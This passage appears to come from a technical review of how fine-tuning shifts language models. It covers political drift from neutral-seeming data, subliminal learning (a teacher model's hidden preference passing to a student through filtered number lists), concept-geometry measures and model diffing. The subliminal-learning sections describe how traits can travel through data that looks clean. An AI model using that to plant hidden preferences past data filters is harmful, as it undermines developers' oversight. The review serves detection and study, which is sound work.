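Fine-tuning can also shift a model's political views when the training data never mentions a party or politician. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Claude write three answers to each of 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the optimal tax base. All the answers were in dry academic prose, but one favoured free markets, one stressed market failures and inequality, and one was balanced. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each type of answer for four epochs.

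Graham and colleagues then tested the models with about 500 prompts on a wide range of subjects. A judge, also GPT-4.1, placed each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a prompt $p$ is the difference between the average scores of repeated answers:

$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}_{\text{tuned}}(p) - \bar{s}_{\text{original}}(p)$$

A negative shift is a move to the right. The averages for some of the subjects were:

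| Subject | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of ten subjects | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Scores from three other judge models showed almost exactly the same pattern across subjects, although the size of the shifts varied somewhat between judges. The confidence intervals account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

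The balanced model is the most informative control, and it moved to the right. GPT-4.1 starts out left of centre, so training on even-handed economics may pull it to the right. Subtracting the balanced model's shift on criminal justice from the other models' shifts leaves a move of 0.21 to the right for the right-leaning data and 0.31 to the left for the left-leaning data. Before this adjustment, the shifts were 0.32 and 0.20, so the right-leaning data appeared to have the larger effect.

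On some tests, the control model, trained on balanced data, moved at least as far as the right-leaning model. The Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The original model scored −8.38, the right-leaning model −4.00 and the balanced model −3.50. On prompts designed to elicit hard-right views, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 in both the right-leaning and balanced models. When the researchers repeated the main experiment on the open model Gemma-3 12B, the right-leaning data moved it by −0.04 and the balanced data by −0.06. Left-leaning data moved the models to the left on all these measures of political position. The difference between the left- and right-leaning models is well supported, but how much the right-leaning slant adds to the effect of ordinary economics training depends on the test.

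The researchers also checked the result without a judge, by making the models choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. Initially, they always listed the right-leaning answer first. The right-leaning model chose the left-leaning answer 23% of the time in this order, but 62% of the time when the order was reversed. Its measured shift was 38 percentage points with the fixed order and 27 when averaged over both orders. A forced choice can also hide a shift if the original model already strongly favors one side. The original model chose the left-leaning answer to 96% of the questions on criminal justice, so left-leaning training could add only four percentage points.

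Data a company might use had similar effects. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance produced about three-quarters of the shift the academic answers did, in either direction. A set of 50 answers to workplace questions moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15 on average, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data. The workplace advice had a clear slant. One answer, for example, warned that requiring everyone in the office five days a week unfairly burdens carers and disabled staff. A company could adopt that as staff policy without wanting its model's views on criminal justice to change. No workplace dataset had the opposite slant, so this result lacks the check that the economics data provides.

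Adding 200 ordinary assistant examples to the 200 economics answers halved the leftward shift, to 0.10, and reduced the rightward one to 0.02. Graham and colleagues suggest that the rightward shift is easier to dilute because it works against GPT-4.1's existing leaning.

### Distance from the training subject

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at ICML 2026, fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations to test whether the resulting shift weakens as questions get further in meaning from the training data. It used direct political questions, broader questions about worldview and a separate task that measures gender bias. The shift did shrink with this semantic distance, but the training still affected the gender-bias task. A developer who sees almost no shift on distant questions therefore cannot assume that the training has not affected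 the model on other tasks.

The economics results fit this pattern only partly. Right-leaning data moved views on criminal justice more than twice as far as it moved cultural taste, but left-leaning data moved both by 0.20. Distance in meaning may also be the wrong measure for political views. Gun control and music are far apart in meaning, yet a reader can often guess a person's views on one from their views on the other.

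The ICML study also trained models on generated documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in later tasks. The study concludes that stated preferences affect later behaviour more readily than beliefs presented as facts. However, the conversations and documents differed in subject as well as format, and liberal or conservative conversations are more obviously related to gender than documents about farming are. Documents can affect later tasks that require facts they contain, as in Slocum and colleagues' smart-oven test.

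### The sports-team experiment

People also associate politics with region, and Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether a model would make the same association. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy's 98 answers named teams from coastal US states, and the other's 99 named teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

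Terry chose nine questions in advance, each to be answered with a number from 0 to 9. One asked how much the model supports gay marriage. Terry recorded the probability each model gave its five most likely answers. The original model put more than 95% on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and their answers sometimes shifted a lot. The original was almost certain to rate its support for gay marriage at 9, but both fine-tuned models occasionally answered 1. They also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original answered 5.

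The two models answered most questions similarly rather than moving in opposite directions, and their answers had no consistent political leaning. Both supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, and abortion, usually a liberal one, more than the original model did.

Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions. The original model often responds that it has no personal views, whereas every training example states a preference. Some of the change may also be noise, because the fine-tuned models were less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes responded that it had meant 9. An average rating would not reveal this instability. If a model that always answered 5 began answering 1 and 9 equally often, its average would stay at 5, so the results should also include the spread of the answers.

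Taste can nevertheless carry political associations. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about music, with one version preferring country and the other pop, indie and hip-hop. On the Political Compass's social scale, where negative scores are libertarian and positive ones authoritarian, the country version moved from −8.10 to +6.10 and the other version to −8.82. It is unclear why training on music preferences shifted political views when training on sports preferences did not. The experiments used different models, and the music answers often gave reasons, while the sports answers were only names. To check that models recognise the association, Graham and colleagues also had six judge models label the music answers and the forced-choice options without seeing the intended leaning. The judges agreed with it 92% of the time. Terry did not check whether Qwen connects coastal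 and Southern teams with opposing politics.

### Paired datasets and a control

If Terry had trained only the coastal model and it had become more supportive of welfare spending, the result would have seemed to confirm the prediction, even though the Southern model might have changed just as much. A single dataset can show that the model changed, but to show that it followed a cultural association, researchers need a second dataset with the opposite leaning and the same questions, length and tone.

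If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shifts of the two models, they can be divided into a shared part and an opposed part:

$$\text{shared} = \frac{s_A + s_B}{2} \qquad \text{opposed} = \frac{s_A - s_B}{2}$$

In the economics experiment, the shifts on criminal justice were +0.20 for left-leaning data and −0.32 for right-leaning data. The average of the two, which is the shift they share, is −0.06. Each differs from that average by 0.26, in opposite directions, so most of the change followed the slant of the data.

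A control then shows how much of the shared part comes from training of this general kind. For the sports teams, it could be a third copy trained on about 100 answers to "What's your favorite vegetable?" Suppose each model rates its agreement with more welfare spending from 0 to 9, in several wordings, with these invented averages:

| Model | Before | After | Shift | Shift minus control's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
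| Coastal teams | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Southern teams | 5.0 | 6.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Vegetables (control) | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 0 |

The vegetable model also moved 1.0 point, so learning to state favourites accounts for that much of the coastal model's 1.5-point shift. The two sports models moved 0.5 and 0.1 points further than the vegetable model, and the average of these, 0.3, may come from talking about sport. Only the remaining 0.2, by which the coastal model is above that average and the other sports model is below it, fits the regional association. With one training run per dataset, a difference that small could easily be chance.

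The choice of control affects the figures in the last column but not the opposed part. If the vegetable model had moved by 0.4, both sports models would show larger net shifts, but the gap between them would still be 0.4 and the opposed part would still be 0.2. This makes the opposed part useful for testing political views, because nobody can be sure that a "balanced" political dataset is neutral.

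### Subliminal learning

So far, a reader could see the preference in the training data, even if its consequences were surprising. In subliminal learning, the data contains no visible trace of the preference at all. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025, in the experiment mentioned earlier:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
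3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it chose owls more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a starting model. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse why this matters when the teacher has acquired its trait through training. Let $d$ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and let $J$ describe how the student's outputs on the unrelated data respond to each weight. While the models are close, their outputs differ by about $Jd$. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

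$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. Suppose the teacher's two weights are higher than the student's by 3 and 1, and the output is the sum of the weights. The outputs then differ by 4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 both of the student's weights rise by 0.4. If the first weight also affects a preference for owls, that preference grows too. A student with a different starting model may use its weights differently, so it need not pick up the preference by copying the outputs.

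The argument assumes small steps, and Li, Ying and colleagues tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits. It also does not directly cover a teacher that merely follows an instruction about owls, because that teacher has the same weights as the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because it helps to predict the numbers. The shift acts as a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When Blank and colleagues removed this vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the preference barely transferred.

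Their account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Among 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the student tended to acquire a preference for an animal if adding that animal's vector to the original model's activations produced the same preference (correlation 0.75). For four animals, adding the vector had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. Different models represent the same animal with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

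Researchers disagreed about how much subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, but they used the same learning rate for every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate for each rank and found that preferences transferred best at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, the preference also transferred strongly under full fine-tuning, so subliminal learning does not require LoRA. These results are for the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Even so, using a low-rank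 LoRA is a poor way to prevent this side effect.

Nief and colleagues' results give another reason to test a model with the system prompt used in training. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using rank-32 LoRA and Qwen's standard system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 13% when tested without one.

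Subliminal learning is also less reliable than the owl example suggests. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method with an instructed teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed for more complex views, such as the claim that AI is superior to humans. However, the teacher and student do not always need to share a starting model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a related effect also crosses between models. In that method, researchers take an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers and select the examples that a biased teacher would favour.

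Developers who use one model to write another's training data can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from a different family, as Graham and colleagues did when they used Claude to write answers for GPT-4.1.

The test questions also need to be broad. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story. A student may also acquire a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a teacher that its favourite colour was emerald, and the student's log-probability for green rose more than for emerald. A developer who tracked only "emerald" could miss most of the change. In 75% of 900 tests with colours, animals and cities, another answer gained more than the teacher's preference.

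## Measuring how concepts move relative to one another inside the model

The tests so far detect a change only if a question reveals it, and a developer can easily track the wrong word, as in the emerald example. A developer who has the weights of both the original and fine-tuned models can also compare their activations. If fine-tuning has moved the vector for "vermilion" closer to the vector for "joy", the two concepts have become associated in the geometric sense, even if no prompt has produced an odd answer. The shift may not affect answers, so the developer still needs to check the model's behaviour.

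### Collecting the concept vectors

A concept vector is a word's average activation over many sentences. To measure how such vectors move:

1. Choose the concept words, the words they might move towards, and a few hundred unrelated words.
2. For each word, collect neutral sentences that contain it and do not come from the training data.
3. Choose several layers, from early to late, and the token positions to record, usually those of the word itself.
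4. Run both models on the same sentences and save the activations.
5. Average the activations for each word, then subtract the average over all words, separately for each model and layer.
6. Compute the measures described below.
7. Repeat the comparison with control models. The changes they show are the noise floor.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used this kind of average to study eight open models. For each of 5,000 common nouns, they took 50 sentences from web text and averaged the activations at the noun. If a model split the noun into several tokens, they averaged over those too. They left out the vectors that enter the first layer, because a word's vectors there are the same in every sentence.

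The choice of sentences affects the result. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at a word reflects only that word and the words before it. Fifty sentences that begin with "Vermilion" would give the same vector fifty times. Sentences about paint and sentences about sunsets will give different vectors, and fine-tuning may have changed only one of them. A simple check is to split each word's sentences randomly into two halves and repeat the measurement on each half. If joy and vermilion move closer in only one half, a few sentences are probably responsible.

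Both models also need to run at the same numerical precision. People often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that rounding alone changed a model's CKA by 1.4% at 8 bits and 4.2% at 4 bits. Someone who compared a 4-bit fine-tuned model with a full-precision original would mistake that change for an effect of the fine-tuning data.

### Removing the direction that all words share

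Activations in a language model tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose the vectors for "joy" and "water" are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their similarity is 0.98, because the shared 10 is much larger than the components that differ. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1.

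If fine-tuning adds 20 to the first number of every word's vector, the raw similarity of joy and water rises to 0.998, as if they had become more closely associated, but their centred similarity is still −1. With real data, the average should cover hundreds of words, because one moving word can shift the average of a small set. The shift common to all words is worth saving separately because it can reveal the subject of the training data.

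### The measures

In the formulas below, $v_w$ is the centred vector of word $w$ in the original model and $v'_w$ is its centred vector in the fine-tuned one. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The simplest measure compares a word with itself before and after training, $\cos(v_w, v'_w)$. To find out whether two concepts have moved closer together, the developer computes the change in their similarity:

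$$\Delta(u, w) = \cos(v'_u, v'_w) - \cos(v_u, v_w)$$

A word-association score instead compares a word with two sets of words, $A$ and $B$:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(v_w, v_a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(v_w, v_b)$$

The score comes from the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017 and May and colleagues extended from words to sentences in 2019. It is a word's average similarity to one set of words, $A$, minus its average similarity to another set, $B$. Suppose $A$ contains "happiness" and "delight", and $B$ contains "water" and "sand". If the average similarity of "vermilion" rises from 0.12 to 0.40 for $A$ and from 0.28 to 0.32 for $B$, its score rises from −0.16 to 0.08. This increase of 0.24 excludes the 0.04 rise in similarity common to both sets.

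Principal angles compare the main directions in which the two models' concept vectors vary. If the columns of $Q$ and $Q'$ are the $k$ strongest directions in each model, all perpendicular and of length one, the angles satisfy

$$\cos \theta_i = \sigma_i(Q^{\top} Q')$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. The smallest angle belongs to the best-matching pair of directions, the next to the best match perpendicular to those, and so on. A floor and a wall share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

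CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares the relations among all the concepts at once. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each concept's centred vector in the original model, and $Y$ the same table for the fine-tuned model. The linear version, which is the most common, is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is equivalent to listing the dot products of every pair of concepts in each model, then taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. It therefore depends on how the concepts relate to one another and not on which way they point.

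### A two-dimensional example

Four concepts are enough to show how the measures can disagree. Suppose fine-tuning rotates every vector by 90 degrees and then moves vermilion to the same place as joy:

| Concept | Original | After the rotation | After moving vermilion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Vermilion | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Water | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
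| Teacher | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The rotation leaves the angle between any two concepts unchanged, so CKA is 1. The cosine between each concept's old and new vectors is 0, which on its own would suggest a complete change. The model's answers may also stay the same. For example, if the next layer multiplies joy's original vector (1, 0) by the weights (2, 0), the score is 2. If training also rotates those weights to (0, 2), the rotated vector (0, 1) still gets a score of 2.

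Moving vermilion changes its similarity to joy from 0 to 1, to water from 0 to −1 and to teacher from −1 to 0. CKA falls to 0.74. (The similarities use the coordinates in the table, while CKA centres them again.) Vermilion's before-and-after cosine, however, is now 1, because the move happened to undo the rotation. The cosine therefore shows movement in every concept except vermilion, even though vermilion is the only one whose relations to all the others changed. Both principal angles stay at 0 because the concepts always span the same two dimensions.

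### Separating a real shift from chance

None of these measures has a threshold above which a change is real, so researchers have to use controls to set one. For example, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on clean data and on data with deliberate errors, then compared the two fine-tuned versions of each model.

The lowest centred kernel alignment (CKA) between clean models trained with different seeds was 0.890. The models trained on corrupted data that the researchers compared with this baseline scored 0.11 to 0.42 against a clean model. Wrong answers in the training data changed the activations most, and spelling and grammar mistakes in the prompts changed them less. Centred cosine similarity showed the same pattern. Rotation alone cannot explain the low CKA scores, because rotating the activations does not change CKA.

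The floor of 0.890 may still understate how much chance contributed. The clean models reached about 94% accuracy on a sentiment task with every seed. When 40% of the labels were wrong, Llama-2's accuracy across three seeds was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Because the noisy runs varied far more than the clean ones, the dataset under study needs several seeds as well as the control.

Resampling the concept words does not replace extra runs with different seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), benchmark scores varied about twice as much from seed to seed as the choice of test questions would explain.

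A high CKA for a dozen concepts is weak evidence that nothing changed, because two unrelated sets of vectors that small would also score high. Random vectors in a layer with 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so one set of twelve has almost the same relations as any other. Two such sets would have a CKA of about 0.997, compared with about 0.45 for two sets of 5,000.

The same issue affects *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026), which fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 general instructions at four LoRA ranks. It trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the tuned and original activations, then compared their features with those from existing autoencoders for the original model. The new features had an average cosine similarity of just 0.071 to their closest original matches, and the principal angles averaged about 74 degrees. The paper concludes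 that LoRA's features occupy a largely separate part of the activation space.

Each feature's score is the best of 16,384 comparisons, and in 3,584 dimensions the best random match would have an average cosine of about 0.066. The paper gives the chance level as about 0, which is right for a single random pair. Two random sets of 256 directions would have an average principal angle of about 77 degrees. The new features therefore resemble the original ones barely more than random directions would. This fits the idea that LoRA adds new structure, but two autoencoders trained separately on the original model might also match poorly. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks this comparison.

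### Large changes behind a high average

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared two ways of measuring the same change. Copies of Gemma 3 1B learned one task each, such as school mathematics or judging whether one sentence follows from another. At all three layers measured, the before-and-after cosine of the activations stayed at 0.96 or above. Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the features:

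| Training task | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. Chopra also did not centre the activations, so the direction that all words share probably raised the cosines. The features, however, may exaggerate the change, because the autoencoder sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a slight shift can switch it off. Without a model trained on neutral data for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the drop to 0.557 came from the particular task.

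CKA can also hide detail because concepts with long vectors contribute most to the dot products, so a few of them can keep the score high while many others rearrange. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that avoids some of this. It groups tokens with similar activations into clusters in each model, then checks whether the same pairs of tokens share a cluster in both. When the layers of Qwen3-8B were compared with one another, linear CKA was close to its maximum across most of the network, while the new measure distinguished several groups of layers.

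### Which concepts changed

An average also doesn't show which concepts moved. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, examined the changes word by word. They could not read GPT-4o-mini's activations because its weights are private, so they built a vector for each word from the model's own ratings. It rated each word from 0 to 5 on eleven scales, such as how strongly people experience the concept by seeing, hearing or using their hands. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others.

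To compare the overall structure, they correlated the distances between all pairs of words in the model's ratings with the same distances in the human ratings. The correlation rose from 0.192 before training to 0.724 after it. They also ranked the words by how closely each word's eleven ratings matched the human ones. The rankings before and after training were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.047.

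Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning corrected the worst concepts most. The near-zero correlation between the error rankings before and after training is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the remaining errors were random, the correlation would also be near zero, and the words with the largest original errors would tend to improve most simply because they had more room to. But the new ranking is not entirely random, since a model fine-tuned on Dutch ratings ranked the words in partly the same order as the English one, with a correlation of 0.368.

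The Dutch training covered only the six sensory scales, but it also improved the match on the five movement scales, from 0.105 to 0.345. A model fine-tuned instead on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge mostly kept the original ranking (0.656). Listing the concepts that moved most for each of two seeds is more useful to a developer than reporting the average alone. A concept near the top of both lists is a good candidate for a behavioural test.

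### Changes by layer and their importance

Several studies find the largest changes late in the network. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, question-answering and translation data. They used CKA to compare the original and fine-tuned versions at every layer, and similarity fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The features in Chopra's study also changed most at the deepest layer measured.

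Specht and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in Tulu 3, a series of models built from Llama-3.1-8B in published stages. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, changed the concepts most. Similarity to the original model dropped sharply between layers 14 and 15, stayed low until about layer 22, recovered, and dropped again at the last layer. A developer who recorded only the last few layers would have missed the change in the middle layers.

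A large difference in a late layer may have begun in earlier layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so small differences can accumulate. In Prasanth K's LoRA models, the average length of the difference from the original activations grew about eighteenfold between layers 5 and 38.

Nor do the layers that change most have to be the ones that matter most for the task. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between the model's components contributes to a correct answer. They ran the model on a normal input $x$ and on a corrupted input with the important words masked. A connection from component $u$ to component $v$ then gets the score

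$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla_{a_v} L(x) \cdot \Delta a_v \right] \right|$$

Here $\Delta a_v$ is the change that corrupting $u$ causes in the input to $v$. The gradient estimates how strongly that change affects $L$, the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. The researchers kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task.

Because the score is only an approximation, Li, Sen and colleagues checked it by replacing the signals on these connections with those from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% when they did the same to 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. (Attention patterns record how much each word draws on the words before it.) They describe the relationship between change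 and importance as weak but give no coefficient.

Their scores measure importance for the task the model was trained on. A side effect may depend on other connections, so a layer that matters little for translation could still be the one that makes the model call polluted water vermilion. In another of their experiments, which is closer to the problem of side effects, fine-tuning on one task often damaged another, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important connections. Freezing the shared components during training improved performance on the second task in all nine cases tested, by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Finding the parts that an existing ability depends on may therefore be a better way to protect it than finding the parts that changed most.

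### Checking a shift against behaviour

Activations can change a great deal without affecting the results of a behavioural test. Prasanth K's LoRA models differed internally from the original model but gave the same outputs on the test prompts. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image-recognition networks on a series of tasks while repeating examples from earlier ones. The networks still performed well on the first task, although their activations for its images kept drifting. The relations between the images' vectors were much more stable than the individual vectors, which is another reason to prefer measures of relations.

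Behavioural tests are sometimes too coarse to detect changes in a model's outputs. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes low-rank fine-tuning that reorganised the activations of TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral models, while the share of harmful requests they refused stayed at about 2% to 3%. Their next-word probabilities did change during training, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the flat refusal rate that the internal changes had no effect on outputs.

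Researchers also disagree about whether association scores predict biased behaviour. According to Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across many models and found no reliable correlation. Much of the negative evidence comes from older models with one fixed vector per word, so Jeliński and colleagues tried again with the activations of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They described each sentence $x$ by its similarities to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences:

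$$r(x) = \left[\cos(e(x), e(a_1)), \ldots, \cos(e(x), e(a_{1000}))\right]$$

Here $e(x)$ is the sentence's average activation in the last layer and $a_1$ to $a_{1000}$ are the anchors. Because each model computes its own similarities to the same anchors, the lists are easier to compare than raw activations. The association score measures whether sentences about a social group lie closer to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones.

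The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on harmful and harmless data, then blended the two versions in different proportions so that bias increased gradually. The change in the score correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, training method and benchmark. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.84. Results were weaker with LoRA, and for Gemma on one benchmark the correlation disappeared (−0.04). Each blended model supplied data on several social groups, and those data are not independent. When the researchers allowed for this by resampling whole models, the correlation remained clearly different from zero in 14 combinations. These models ranged from deliberately harmless to deliberately harmful, so a small accidental shift would be harder to detect.

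A developer with one fine-tuned model can look for a similar correlation across word pairs. For thirty or more pairs, such as joy and vermilion, the developer records how much fine-tuning changed the pair's similarity and how much it changed the second word's probability on prompts about the first, as for a priming score. If the second word's probability rose most in the pairs whose similarity rose most, the geometry is a useful guide to this model's behaviour. If there is no relationship, a large shift in one pair is only a reason to test that pair with more prompts.

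Schiekiera and colleagues' experiments suggest a test that uses only the model's answers. They gave each model a cue word with 16 candidates and asked it to choose the two most closely related to the cue. With 313 of these lists, they could compare a cue with every other word in their vocabulary. They also asked 126 times for five free associations to each cue. The forced choices matched the similarities inside the model substantially better than the free associations did, probably because free associations leave most pairs of words without any data. Giving the same lists to the original and fine-tuned models would show whether the fine-tuned model chooses vermilion for joy more often. The order of the candidates should vary, as in any forced-choice test.

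These comparisons do not show that the shift caused the change in behaviour. Activation patching tests this more directly. The developer runs the original model on "The colour of joy is", but replaces its activation at "joy" in one layer with the fine-tuned model's. Suppose "vermilion" has a probability of 0.02 in the original model, 0.30 in the fine-tuned model and 0.20 in the patched model. The shift at that position then produces about two-thirds of the increase. If the direction of the shift matters, a random change of the same length should leave the probability near 0.02 instead of also raising it to 0.20.

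A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the original model's later layers may not respond to the shift the way the fine-tuned model's do. The developer can then try the reverse patch, which puts the original model's activation for "joy" into the fine-tuned model. If the probability of "vermilion" falls from 0.30 towards 0.02, the fine-tuned model depends on the shift, even though the shift alone was not enough to change the original model's output.

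## Reading the training subject from the differences between two models

Model diffing compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Some diffing methods produce words or whole texts instead of a score, which helps someone who has no idea which concepts to look at. CKA only measures how much a model's activations have changed, and activation patching only tests whether one particular shift affects an answer. Developers usually know the subject of their dataset, but the methods that produce text can reveal features of the data that they never noticed, such as an invented expert who appears in thousands of documents.

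Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrowly fine-tuned model's activations often reveal its training subject even when it processes unrelated text. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

### Averaging the activation differences

The first stage needs no knowledge of the training data:

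1. Take 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Run both models on each sample and save the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
3. At each position, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all samples.

For position $j$ and samples $x_1$ to $x_N$, the result is

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right]$$

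where $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at that position. Suppose the differences on three texts, about football, taxes and gardening, are (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1). Their average is (3, 0). The second number depended on the text and cancelled out, while the first is a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it reads. Centring the activations, which makes similarity scores more reliable, would throw this shift away.

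The early positions are a sensible place to look because the bias towards the training topic and style is strongest in a text's first tokens. When Minder and colleagues extended the analysis to 128 positions, the most informative position varied between models, but later positions generally carried less information.

### Turning the average into words with Patchscope

Patchscope, a technique that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, translates the averaged difference from a list of numbers into words by making the model continue a pattern. The prompt pairs a few words with themselves, as in "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the averaged difference and records which words the model predicts. If the difference resembles the model's vector for "cake", the model is likely to predict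 "cake".

The difference has to be strong enough to affect the prediction but not so strong that it produces nonsense. Minder and colleagues rescaled it to the usual length of an activation, tried 30 strengths and had GPT-5 mini pick the one that produced the most coherent list of words. They also used three prompts with different example words and kept only the words that ranked high for all three, which removed most of the words that came from the prompts.

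For a copy of Gemma 3 1B trained on false baking tips, the top words included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean for "art" and "science". At the best position, a judge rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 words as relevant, depending on the kind of fine-tuned model. Average activations from either model alone gave far fewer relevant words. A simpler technique, the logit lens, feeds the difference straight into the model's final step, which converts activations into word scores. It also worked, but less well.

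### Steering with the difference

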